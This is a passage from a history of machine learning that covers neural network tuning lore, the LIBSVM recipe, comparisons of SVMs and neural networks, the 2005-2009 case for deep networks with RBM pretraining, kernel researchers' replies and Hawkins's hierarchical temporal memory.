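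Practitioners did have written help. Warren Sarle of the software company SAS kept a list of frequently asked questions for the internet discussion group on neural networks. *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7* (Sarle, 2002), the part on training, ran to 3,496 lines, and one of the questions Sarle listed was "Help! My NN won't learn! What should I do?"

Sarle told readers that no theory gave the number of hidden units needed for any particular function. In one of his examples, a network must learn a smooth hill in the middle of a flat plain from 441 points. If the output unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, a few hidden units can fit the hill, but they leave false ridges and valleys on the plain, and removing them takes dozens more units. With an S-shaped curve on the output unit, every strongly negative sum comes out close to zero, so the plain is flat almost automatically, though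 the top of the hill ends up too low. A beginner looking at the error would probably have added hidden units, and would have had little reason to think of changing the output unit.

Researchers passed on much of this knowledge by word of mouth. In 1996 they held a workshop at NIPS, the field's main conference, to start writing it down, and the book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* followed in 1998. According to its introduction, reprinted in the second edition (Montavon, Orr and Müller, 2012), most tricks were "hidden in people's heads" or in the back pages of conference papers. Newcomers therefore wasted a lot of time wondering why their networks trained so slowly and performed so badly. The first chapter, *Efficient Backprop* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), presented tricks and explained why they work.

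A network with two weights shows why training could be so slow. Suppose the error is *w*² + 100*v*² and the step size is η. Each correction multiplies *w* by 1 − 2η and *v* by 1 − 200η. If η is above 0.01, *v* overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. But with η at 0.009, *w* shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step. An error surface becomes this lopsided when one input varies ten times as much as another, so rescaling the inputs before training can make it much faster. A user who didn't know this would see training crawl or diverge without knowing why.

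Deciding when to stop training was a research topic in itself. The usual method is to set some examples aside, track the network's error on them during training, and keep the weights from the point where that error was lowest. The error falls at first and then rises as the network begins to overfit, but a small rise may be temporary, and it isn't obvious how long to wait before stopping. Lutz Prechelt's chapter in the volume that Montavon and colleagues edited compares stopping rules over 1,296 training runs, on 12 problems with 24 network designs. Rules that waited longer improved generalization by about 4 per cent on average, but training took about four times as long.

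Weight decay was even harder to tune. According to Sarle, a network needs at least three decay constants, because the weights into, between and out of the hidden layers need different amounts of decay, and tuning them all "often requires vast amounts of computation". He preferred the Bayesian methods of Neal and MacKay, which estimate the constants from the data. By the late 1990s, these methods offered a principled replacement for part of the art, but they were much harder to program.

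Even a user who settled all of this could get a different network on each run. The starting weights must be random because two hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical corrections and stay identical. Around 1990, Kolen and Pollack measured how much the random start mattered in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*. They trained networks with two hidden units on XOR under 114 combinations of step size, momentum and starting range, for up to 50,000 passes through the four examples. Few runs failed when the starting weights lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but with ranges between ±2 and ±4, the failure rate varied from 5 to 50 per cent.

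Kolen and Pollack then varied two of the starting weights over a fine grid, training 40,000 networks for each picture using more than 200 workstations. The boundaries between starting points that led to different results looked like fractals. In one region, starting weights that differed by a few hundred-thousandths could produce quite different networks, even though the networks were learning OR, a function that doesn't need a hidden unit. They thought engineers had no reason to worry, since anyone who finds good weights can copy them, but that scientists did, because nobody could replicate a published result without the exact starting weights.

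### The recipe for an SVM

SVM software was much easier to use. *SVMlight* (Joachims, 1999) had one command to train a classifier and another to apply it. Its worked example used the words in Reuters news articles to recognise those about corporate acquisitions, with 2,000 articles for training and 600 for testing. The program was free for scientific use and could handle tens of thousands of training examples. A later version by Joachims handled several hundred thousand.

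Its main rival, *LIBSVM*, came from National Taiwan University. Chang and Lin considered most SVM programs either too complicated or unsuited to large problems, and wanted one that people from other fields could use easily. All the methods in version 2.0 fit in a single file of about 1,000 lines. They later added a script for people who "know NOTHING about SVM", which does everything from preparing the data to choosing the settings.

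That script carries out the recipe in Hsu, Chang and Lin's *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*. The user first scales every measurement to the same range, such as −1 to +1, and applies exactly the same conversion to the test data. The next step is to use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖*x* − *z*‖²), which equals 1 for two identical examples and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Scaling matters because the kernel adds up squared differences. Without scaling, an income difference of $100 would add 10,000 to the sum, while an age difference of 50 years would add only 2,500.

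Two hyperparameters remain. *C* sets the penalty for margin violations, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, so a very large γ lets the SVM memorise individual training examples. Hsu and colleagues recommend trying every pair on a grid, with *C* running from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵ and γ from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³, both in steps of a factor of four. The user scores each pair by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the user trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has served as the test set.

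This grid has 11 values of *C* and 10 of γ, or 110 pairs, and five runs for each pair make 550. The guide's second, finer grid around the best pair has 17 values of each parameter, which adds 289 × 5 = 1,445 runs, and a final training on all the data brings the total to 1,996. So the SVM recipe needed about as much searching as a thorough search for a neural network would have, but nobody had to think about it. In the guide's own example, the finer search raised accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.6 per cent.

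Hsu and colleagues also show what happened to people who skipped the recipe. Three users had sent in problems on which their SVMs did badly, and the guide works through each of them:

| Problem | User's own accuracy | Default settings, unscaled | Default settings, scaled | Scaled and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astroparticle physics | 75.2% | 66.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Bioinformatics | 36% | 56.5% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
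| Vehicle | 4.9% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

Scaling fixed almost all of the physicist's problem. The vehicle problem also needed tuning. The user's SVM at first got 2 of 41 test cases right, which is strange for a problem with two classes, because reversing every answer would have got 39 right. Training had presumably produced a classifier that gave nearly every case the same label, which was wrong for most of this test set. The final figure is also rough, because there were only 41 test cases.

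Careless users could therefore fail as badly with SVMs as with neural networks. Hsu and colleagues referred readers to Sarle's neural network FAQ for the reasons to scale data, since most of the same considerations apply to SVMs. But SVM users had a one-page procedure for avoiding these failures.

### How the methods compared

Rich Caruana of Cornell University spent several years studying how much these differences mattered. In an undated talk, *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, he asked whether SVMs had replaced neural nets. He and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a comparison in 2006 that became one of the two best known in the field. They tested methods including boosted trees, bagged trees (which average many decision trees), SVMs and neural networks on 11 data sets, and scored them on eight performance measures.

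A follow-up by Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, shows the limits of the 2006 study. Each method had trained on only 5,000 examples, although one of the data sets contained more than 500,000. The average data set had about 50 measurements per example, and none had more than 200. The eight performance measures were also so strongly correlated that using all of them may have made the results look more certain than they were.

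The follow-up used 11 problems with between 761 and 685,569 measurements per example, and as much training data as each problem naturally offered. Caruana and colleagues scored ten methods on accuracy, squared error and how well they ranked examples, and divided each score by that of the median method. Random forests came first overall with 1.010, followed by neural networks with 1.004, and boosted trees and SVMs with 1.003 each. On the problems with the fewest measurements, the results agreed with earlier studies, and boosted trees did especially well. On accuracy alone, boosted trees came first, SVMs third and neural networks fifth.

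The gap between second and fourth place is too small to mean much, but Caruana and colleagues tried far fewer settings for the neural networks than for the SVMs. For the neural networks, they tried nine combinations of hidden units (8, 16 or 32) and step size (three values), and stopped training early. For the SVMs, they tried 145 combinations: 15 values of *C* with a linear boundary, and 13 values with each of ten curved kernels. They were experts using their own software, so a beginner might have done worse. Still, nine settings and early stopping were enough to match the SVM on problems of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that neural networks were a black art.

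Neural networks and bagged trees also gave well-calibrated probabilities without correction, while SVMs and boosted trees did not. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil reported this in a January 2005 abstract of *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, which covered seven methods and about 2,000 models on each problem. In the full paper of the same title, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities after a correction step.

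A larger study a decade later, *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016), had similar results for small networks. Random forests, gradient boosting (a later form of boosting) and SVMs with a Gaussian kernel did best. Networks with one hidden layer were in the next group, level with SVMs that used a polynomial kernel. The study left out very large data sets.

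### How much of the reputation was deserved

The mathematical part of the complaint was valid but narrow, because convexity makes an SVM's result repeatable only once *C* and γ are fixed. Choosing the best pair is not a convex problem, so Hsu and colleagues tried 110 pairs, a procedure they admitted "seems stupid". They defended it partly by saying that users may not feel safe with a shortcut. A neural network user could deal with random starts just as crudely, by training several networks from small starting weights and keeping the best.

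Software accounted for more of the difference. The LIBSVM script turned its developers' experience into a default, whereas most of the experience with neural networks stayed in the laboratories that had it. Someone could have written a similar script for small neural networks, and the nine combinations in the 2008 study come close to one. Developing a new kind of network was harder, because each change usually meant working out the derivatives for backpropagation again and programming them by hand. A network with a mistake in a derivative often still learned, but badly, so it looked just like one with a poor step size.

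Small data sets explain much of the rest. Sarle noted that the choice of decay constant matters most when examples are few, and the bioinformatics user in the guide had 391. But data sets were small partly out of habit, as the 5,000-example limit in the 2006 comparison shows. SVMs were less convenient with more data. Caruana and colleagues found that traditional programs for kernel SVMs "simply cannot handle" some of their problems, so they used an approximate method and limited each run to 30 minutes.

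By 2005, neural networks' reputation as a black art was exaggerated for networks with one hidden layer. It was fairer for deep networks, because almost nobody could train them well by backpropagation alone and there was little published advice on how to do it.

### What changed after 2010

One fix, scaling a unit's starting weights to its number of inputs, was largely a rediscovery. If a unit has 100 inputs of about size 1 and random weights of typical size 1, their weighted sum has a typical size of √100 = 10. A sum that large puts the unit on the flat end of its S-shaped curve, where the slope is almost zero, so backpropagation passes back almost no signal. Weights of typical size 1/√100 = 0.1 keep the sum near 1. *Efficient Backprop* recommended this rule in 1998. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed that the starting weights then in common use were too small for deep networks, so signals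 faded from layer to layer. They proposed a variance of 2/(*n* + *m*) for a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs. When *n* and *m* are equal, this variance is 1/*n*, which gives the same typical weight size, 1/√*n*, as the 1998 rule.

Another fix was to replace the S-shaped curve. The slope of the standard curve is never more than 1/4, so a correction that passes back through five such units shrinks by a factor of at least 4⁵ = 1,024 unless large weights offset this. The rectified linear unit, which Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted in 2010, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the output is positive, so the correction then passes through the unit without shrinking.

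Software changed the daily work more than either. With Theano, which Bengio's group in Montreal developed from about 2008, a researcher wrote only the forward calculation, and the software worked out the derivatives automatically. Google's TensorFlow (2015) and Facebook's PyTorch (2017) brought this to many more people and provided sensible starting weights by default. They also included Adam, a training rule published by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba in 2014, which copes much better with lopsided surfaces like the one above because it gives every weight its own step size. Together with graphics processors, which made each run far shorter, these libraries did for neural networks what LIBSVM had done for SVMs.

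Tuning is still partly a craft for those who train the largest models, because they can't afford even ten full runs to compare settings. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues found a partial solution using the kind of theory that distinguishes lazy networks from those that learn features. If the starting weights and step sizes scale correctly with the width of the network, the best settings for a small network are also nearly the best for a large one. Yang's team tuned a language model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7 per cent as much as training the large model once.

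People still make mistakes. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), engineers at the AI company Hugging Face described training a language model with 3 billion weights. After a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), they noticed that it was doing worse than it should and had to start over. A bug had given the processors that shared each layer the same random numbers for their starting weights.

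## The case Hinton, LeCun and Bengio made for deep networks

Between 2005 and 2009, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio argued that popular methods such as support vector machines could never scale up to artificial intelligence, and that networks with many layers might. They did not claim that neural networks were easier to use or better understood. Bengio and LeCun (2007) made the argument most fully in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter in a book about kernel machines. They wanted methods that could learn to see, plan, reason and understand language with little human help. They accepted the theorem that no method can learn every possible function, and looked for a method suited to the tasks animals and people can do.

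Following Hinton, LeCun and Bengio gave unflattering names to the alternatives. "Defeatism" meant hand-designing the inputs to an SVM for each new task, or the links of a graphical model. This often produced quick results, but they thought AI would need far too many such designs. "Denial" meant trusting that a Gaussian kernel can approximate any function and that the bounds ensure generalization. They called their own strategy "optimism".

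### Template matching

An SVM's decision function is a weighted sum of kernel values, *b* + Σαᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), where each αᵢ includes the sign of the label of training example *x*ᵢ. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the output depends almost entirely on training examples near *x*. Bengio and LeCun called such machines "little more than souped-up template matchers".

Whole images make poor templates because a capital U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with the same U moved a few pixels to the side. An SVM that compares pixels therefore needs separate templates for different positions, slants and sizes. Moving, turning and stretching a letter involves six independent adjustments. If ten templates cover the range of each adjustment, covering every combination takes a million for one letter. Researchers call this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality.

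Bengio and LeCun thought the number of measurements mattered less than how often the right answer changes from one region to the next. They relied on Michael Schmitt's 2002 theorem that a constant plus *k* Gaussians of equal width can cross zero at most 2*k* times along a straight line. If a line crosses a wavy boundary 19 times, an SVM built from such Gaussians needs at least 10 of them to reproduce the boundary, even if one short formula describes the wave. They admitted that a much simpler boundary may do nearly as well when few examples lie close to the true one.

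### Parity

Bengio and LeCun used the example of parity, which Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron. The input is a row of bits, and the label is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any single bit changes the label, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Bengio and LeCun noted that an SVM trained on some of the inputs may predict nearly the opposite of parity on the rest.

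Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), proved that a machine with Gaussians of equal width, centred on possible inputs, needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ of them to get parity right everywhere. A short argument shows why. Let *q* be the kernel's value for two inputs that differ in one bit, so that its value for inputs that differ in *m* bits is *q*ᵐ. Solving for the coefficients of a machine that gets every input right gives

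αₓ = *y*ₓ*S*ₓ − *bc*

for each input *x*, where *y*ₓ is the correct label and *S*ₓ and *c* are positive numbers. If *b* is zero or positive, every input labelled −1 must have a negative coefficient. If *b* is negative, every input labelled +1 must have a positive one. Either way, half of all the inputs need a Gaussian of their own. An SVM can only place Gaussians on its training examples, so for 20 bits it needs at least 524,288 of them.

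A neural network can compute the parity of 20 bits with 19 copies of the two-unit XOR network, each combining the running answer with one more bit. That takes 38 units and 95 connections. Arranging the copies as a tree, like a knockout tournament, reduces the depth to five rounds.

Parity is strong evidence against local kernels but only weak evidence for depth, because a network with a single hidden layer does well too. With 20 hidden units, the first can switch on when at least one bit is on, the second when at least two are on, and so forth. Output weights that alternate between +1 and −1 then make the output 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. This network has only 21 units, though it has 420 connections. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) wrote that for parity of *d* bits, the number of parameters grows like 2ᵈ for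 a Gaussian SVM, *d*² for a network with one hidden layer and *d* for a deep network.

The result also concerns what a network can represent, and training may not find the right weights. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that when the label is the parity of an unknown subset of many bits, the corrections from backpropagation carry almost no information about which bits are in the subset.

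### Why several layers can need fewer units

The argument for depth came mainly from the theory of logic circuits. Johan Håstad had proved in the 1980s that for every *k*, a small circuit with *k* + 1 layers can compute some functions that require an exponentially large circuit with only *k* layers. Engineers use extra layers to keep adders small. A circuit that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, carrying as it goes, grows in proportion to the number of digits, while a two-layer circuit may need exponentially many gates. But Håstad's theorem covers circuits of AND and OR gates, and Bengio and LeCun had no equally general theorem for neural networks.

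Matus Telgarsky gave a clear example in 2015. His function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as *x* goes from ½ to 1. Two rectified linear units can compute it. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, because the first copy's output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies use 20 units and produce a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

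With one hidden layer, each rectified linear unit can add only one bend to the graph, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units. A Gaussian SVM that classifies whether the zigzag is above ½ needs at least 512 Gaussians by Schmitt's theorem, because the graph crosses that height 1,024 times. The deep network is small because each layer reuses the output of the layers below it.

Kernel methods can also approximate any function, but as LeCun told kernel researchers at the end of 2007, the theorems that prove this don't show how efficiently a method does it. Bengio and LeCun also claimed that most functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one, but they supported this with an argument from logical formulas rather than a proof about neural networks. They also couldn't prove that recognising a face resembles the zigzag more than it resembles a smooth curve. They thought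 so because people learn simple concepts first and build harder ones from them.

### Learned features

In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to recognise objects in photographs usually started by writing a program to extract features, such as counts of edges in each direction in each part of the image. The SVM received only those features. Bengio and LeCun asked whether researchers would really repeat this work for thousands of kinds of object and every type of text. In summer-school slides, Bengio (2007) wrote that abstractions "MUST be LEARNT", since nobody could supply them all to the machine by hand.

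The best evidence came from NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. LeCun's group photographed each toy from 162 angles under six kinds of lighting, then trained models on images of 25 toys and tested them on images of the other 25. In a harder version, they shifted and rescaled the toys, placed them on cluttered backgrounds and added a category for images with no toy.

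An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, given the raw pixels, misclassified 43.3 per cent of the harder images. A convolutional network misclassified 7.2 per cent and trained in about half the time. The group then removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the 100 numbers that the layer below produced, and the error fell to 5.9 per cent. The SVM therefore classified well once it had suitable features, which the network had learned from the images.

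Few specialists would have given an SVM raw pixels, and a convolutional network has some knowledge of images built in. Bengio and LeCun replied that this knowledge can be written in a few lines of code and applies to any kind of image. That is a fair defence of convolutional networks, but the built-in knowledge still makes NORB a poor test of depth alone.

### Layer-wise pretraining

Except for convolutional networks, networks with three or more hidden layers usually did no better than networks with one or two, and often did worse. In a July 2007 lecture, LeCun (2007) listed how to train deep networks as one of two big problems in machine learning. By then Hinton had a method that trains one layer at a time, without labels, and then adjusts the whole network. Hinton (2005) announced that it could train a network with three hidden layers and 1.7 million connections, and *A Fast Learning Algorithm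 for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) described it in full.

Each layer starts as a restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, which is a simple graphical model. An RBM has visible units, one for each pixel, and hidden units. Every visible unit is connected to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer are not connected to each other. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). If the visible units have states *v*ᵢ and the hidden units *h*ⱼ, the energy of the whole is

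*E*(*v*, *h*) = −Σ*b*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − Σ*c*ⱼ*h*ⱼ − Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ.

The *w*ᵢⱼ are the connection weights, and the biases *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ make a unit more or less likely to be on, regardless of the other units' states. The probability of a state is proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so states with lower energy are more likely.

An RBM with two pixels and one hidden unit can model images in which neighbouring pixels tend to be the same. Suppose both weights are 4, the hidden unit's bias is −4 and each pixel's bias is −2. The energy is then 0 when all three units are on or all are off, 2 when exactly one pixel is on, and 4 when the pixels match each other but not the hidden unit. Adding up the probabilities of the states in which the two pixels match gives 79 per cent.

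Because hidden units are not connected to each other, their probabilities are easy to compute from an image:

*P*(*h*ⱼ = 1 | *v*) = σ(*c*ⱼ + Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ),

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve. In the example, the hidden unit comes on with a probability of 98 per cent if both pixels are on, 50 per cent if one is and 2 per cent if neither is. It has become a detector for a pair of lit pixels. The same kind of formula gives the probability of each pixel from the hidden units.

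Training should make real images probable. The ideal change to a weight is proportional to the average of *v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ when the visible units hold training images, minus the average of *v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ when the RBM produces images of its own. Estimating the second average properly means updating the two layers in turn until the RBM settles down, which can take very long. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, stops early. In its simplest form, the program

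1. puts a training image *v* on the visible units and picks hidden states *h* at random, using the probabilities above;
2. reconstructs the image from *h*, which gives *v*′;
3. computes hidden states *h*′ from the reconstruction;
4. changes each weight by ε(*v*ᵢ*h*ⱼ − *v*′ᵢ*h*′ⱼ), where ε is the step size.

Suppose both pixels are on in the training image and the hidden unit turns on. In the reconstruction, only the first pixel is on, and the hidden unit stays on. The first pixel's weight doesn't change, since 1 − 1 = 0. The second pixel's weight rises by ε, so the hidden unit will be more likely to turn that pixel on next time.

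Once the first RBM is trained, the program freezes its weights, passes all the images through it and uses the activity of its hidden units as training data for a second RBM. The second RBM thus learns patterns among the patterns found by the first. Hinton and colleagues stacked layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units this way, adding the digit labels to the input of the top layer. Each layer took a few hours to train. They proved that adding a layer cannot lower a certain bound on the probability of the data, provided the layers are the same size and training follows the exact rule. Contrastive divergence isn't exact, so the guarantee didn't apply in practice, as they acknowledged.

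Hinton and colleagues also explained why learning without labels should help. A label for one of ten digits supplies at most 3.3 bits of information, while a 784-pixel image supplies far more. A network trained to model the images can therefore have many more weights before it overfits.

In the final stage, they adjusted all the layers together with a slow procedure that preserved the network's ability to generate digits, which brought the total training time to about a week. The more common version, which Bengio's group used, adds an output layer on top of the stack and trains the whole network with labels by backpropagation, just as in ordinary training except for the starting weights.

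### The experiments in Montreal

Hinton's network misclassified 1.25 per cent of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.4 per cent for an SVM. Bengio and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same digits to find out which part of the method was responsible. They chose the settings for each network using separate validation data.

A deep network with random starting weights got 2.4 per cent wrong, which was worse than the 1.9 per cent of a network with one hidden layer. Pretraining with RBMs reduced the deep network's error to 1.2 per cent. Replacing each RBM with an autoassociator, a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer, gave an error of 1.4 per cent, so the RBM was not essential. Pretraining each layer with labels reduced the error only to 2.0 per cent. Bengio and LeCun suggested that a layer trained this way throws away information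 that later layers could have used.

All of these networks fitted the training digits almost perfectly, which could mean that the top layers were making up for badly trained lower ones. Bengio and colleagues tested this by cutting the top hidden layer to 20 units. The deep network without pretraining then failed to fit all the training digits, while the pretrained ones still could. They concluded that pretraining mainly helps backpropagation start near a better solution.

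MNIST is an easy test, so the group built harder ones. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* (2007), Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues made images in which several things varied at once. They put digits on backgrounds of random pixels or pieces of photographs. They also drew rectangles to be classified as tall or wide, and white shapes to be classified as convex or not. All the images were 28 by 28 pixels. The training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 images, and each test set had 50,000. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method got wrong.

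| Task | SVM, Gaussian kernel | Network, one hidden layer | Three layers, autoassociators | Three layers, RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.46 | 3.11 |
| Digits on random pixels | 14.58 | 20.04 | 11.28 | 6.73 |
| Digits on photographs | 22.61 | 27.41 | 23.00 | 16.31 |
| Rectangle outlines | 2.15 | 7.16 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Rectangles made of photographs | 24.04 | 33.20 | 24.05 | 22.50 |
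| Convex shapes | 19.13 | 32.25 | 18.41 | 18.63 |

The deep networks beat the ordinary network on every task. They clearly beat the SVM only when digits had a distracting background. This fits the template argument, since a Gaussian kernel adds up differences over all the pixels, and most of them are background. On plain digits and rectangle outlines, the SVM was slightly ahead. In the results Larochelle and colleagues published for rotated digits, the SVM did better on plain backgrounds and the deep networks did better on photographs, but the group later reissued both data sets and got different figures.

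Larochelle and colleagues also tested a pretrained network with a single, very large hidden layer. On digits with photographs as backgrounds, it got 16.15 per cent wrong, as good as the three-layer network, so all of the improvement over the ordinary network on that task came from pretraining. On digits with random pixels as backgrounds, it got 9.80 per cent wrong, compared with 6.73 per cent for the three-layer network, and it was also somewhat worse on the other four tasks in the table. Depth helped, but less than a comparison with the ordinary network suggests.

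They acknowledged that training one deep network could take more than a day, and that they tried between 50 and 150 combinations of settings for each task. When they made neighbouring background pixels more alike, as they are in real photographs, the deep networks' advantage shrank. On a reduced version of NORB, their deep networks got 51.6 and 48.0 per cent wrong, worse than the SVM's 43.6 per cent and the ordinary network's 43.2. Evidently, LeCun's success on NORB had depended on convolution, and pretraining could not replace it.

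### How kernel researchers replied

Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul of the University of California, San Diego, accepted much of the argument and tried to give kernels the same advantages. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived a kernel from an infinitely wide layer of rectified linear units with random weights. For two inputs at an angle θ, it is

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (1/π)‖*x*‖‖*y*‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ).

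To imitate a second layer, one computes the angle between the two inputs as the first layer represents them and puts it into the same formula. Two inputs of length 1 at right angles have an ordinary inner product of 0. Their similarity is 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. Applying the formula six times takes almost no computation, training the SVM remains a convex problem, and the kernel has no width to tune.

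Cho and Saul tested their new kernel on the tasks from Montreal. On convex shapes, their SVMs got between 17.2 and 20.5 per cent wrong, depending on the version of the kernel, and the best of them beat the deep networks. On rectangles made of photographs, the best got 22.4 per cent wrong, about the same as the RBM network. These comparisons slightly favor the kernels, because the best of the many versions was identified only after testing. SVMs with the new kernels did poorly on digits with backgrounds. For these, Cho and Saul built a machine that selected features and transformed the data layer by layer, partly without labels, in imitation of pretraining. It got 6.4 per cent wrong on backgrounds of random pixels, slightly better than the RBM network, but it did not beat the network on photographic backgrounds, where its best result was 18.4 per cent wrong.

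Kernels could therefore have layers, and *Convex Deep Learning via Normalized Kernels* (2014) still listed the belief that they are inherently shallow as a "common misconception". But stacking a fixed formula does not adapt the features to the task. Cho and Saul's kernel describes an infinite network whose hidden weights stay random, so it has the weakness that worried MacKay about Gaussian processes. Cho and Saul also saw no obvious way to give it the knowledge of images that is built into convolutional networks.

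Other kernel researchers added such knowledge through the data. Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf added copies of the MNIST digits, shifted by a pixel or two, to an SVM's training data and reduced its error to 0.56 per cent. Larochelle and colleagues objected that this requires an expert to know which changes don't affect the label. That is easy to know for a shift, but hard for most variations in a photograph or a sentence.

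Sceptics also had the stronger theoretical case. Bengio and LeCun conceded that their convolutional network had a highly non-convex objective, no explicit protection against overfitting and no useful bound on its errors, but pointed out that it still beat the SVM. A cautious reader in 2009 could fairly have said that the evidence came from small grey images, many of which the advocates of deep networks had designed to be hard for kernels. The evidence did justify trying deep networks on larger problems, which was all that Bengio and LeCun asked for, and they wrote that research on deep architectures was "in its infancy".

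### What lasted

The argument for learned features held up best. After a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, computer vision researchers largely stopped designing features by hand, and other fields followed. Later systems have even less built-in structure than Bengio and LeCun proposed. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that a network with hardly any convolution could match the best convolutional networks at classifying photographs if it was first trained on enough images.

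Current language models have dozens of layers or more, but the reason depth helps is less certain than the circuit argument implied. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the outputs of deep ones on a speech task, and the shallow networks became about as accurate. Shallow networks could evidently represent the function, but training on the original labels had not produced it. When Caruana and others repeated this with small photographs, the networks trained to reproduce deep ones needed several convolutional layers to match their accuracy. Depth may therefore help on some problems by making a good solution easier to learn, and on others by letting a network represent it compactly.

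Layer-wise pretraining did not last. Bengio and LeCun had blamed poor local minima and flat regions for the failure of deep networks, but much of the trouble turned out to come from badly scaled starting weights and S-shaped units, which were simpler to fix. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that deep networks of rectified linear units did about as well without pretraining as with it when they had plenty of labelled data. The 2012 ImageNet winner did not use pretraining, and within a few years RBMs had almost disappeared from new work.

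The idea behind pretraining returned in language models, which engineers now train on a huge amount of unlabelled text to predict the next token, and then adjust with a much smaller set of examples and ratings. As in 2006, most of the learning happens without labels, but backpropagation trains all the layers at once from the start. Bengio and LeCun had hoped that a network with experience of many tasks would learn a new one from a few labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 did this in 2020 for tasks such as translation, using examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

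## Projects that tried to copy the brain, and what became of them

Some researchers in the 2000s agreed with Hinton, LeCun and Bengio that the popular methods would never lead to AI, but wanted to study the brain closely and build what they found there. Most of them had no more faith in backpropagation than in support vector machines. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had taken a few ideas from the brain, such as simple units with adjustable connections, and judged the results mainly by their error on test data. The other researchers thought this followed the brain much too loosely, though they disagreed among themselves about which details of the brain mattered.

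### Hawkins's theory of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, opened a brain research institute in 2002. *On Intelligence* (Hawkins and Blakeslee, 2004) explained his theory to general readers. The neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, has much the same structure everywhere, so Hawkins thought that it uses one method for sight, hearing, touch and language. In his theory, it stores sequences of patterns in a hierarchy and constantly predicts what will come next. He considered prediction the core of intelligence.

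Hawkins wrote that the brain is a neural network, but he didn't expect the neural networks of his day to become intelligent. The usual kind had three rows of units, turned one fixed input into one fixed output, and kept no memory of the moment before. After training, signals flowed through it in one direction only. But in the brain, the fibres running back from the neocortex to the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, outnumber those running forward by almost ten to one. Hawkins also had a practical reason for his doubts. In 1987 a company offered to license its handwriting-recognition neural network for a million dollars. He designed a conventional program in two days instead, and it became the basis of the PalmPilot's text entry.

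He compared neural network researchers to people who want to understand a computer, discover that it consists of transistors, connect three of them and get an amplifier. They can build a radio industry on this discovery without learning anything about computers. The analogy overlooks training, which sets the strengths of a neural network's connections. Adding transistors to an amplifier doesn't produce a computer unless someone designs the wiring, but a larger network trained on more data can acquire abilities that nobody designed.

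Hawkins thought useful prototypes might take only a few years, and hoped that within ten years intelligent machines would be "one of the hottest areas of technology and science". The field did become that popular almost exactly on schedule, but with deep networks trained by backpropagation. Deep networks went on to do things he had given as examples of what computers could not yet do, including telling a cat from a dog, understanding speech and predicting the shape of a protein.

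### How hierarchical temporal memory predicts a sequence

In 2005 Hawkins founded the company Numenta with his business partner Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, a Stanford doctoral student. Its method was hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) describes a mature version with 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. A given input always activates the same 40 columns.

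Suppose HTM has to learn the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After C, the right prediction depends on whether the sequence began with A or X. At first, every cell in the active columns fires. After training, only one cell per active column fires when B follows A, and a different one fires when B follows X. HTM then has two codes for B, which lead to two codes for C, one predicting D and the other Y. If the sequence starts at B, all the cells in B's columns fire and HTM predicts both continuations. With 32 cells in each of 40 columns, a single letter could have 32⁴⁰ codes, or about 10⁶⁰.

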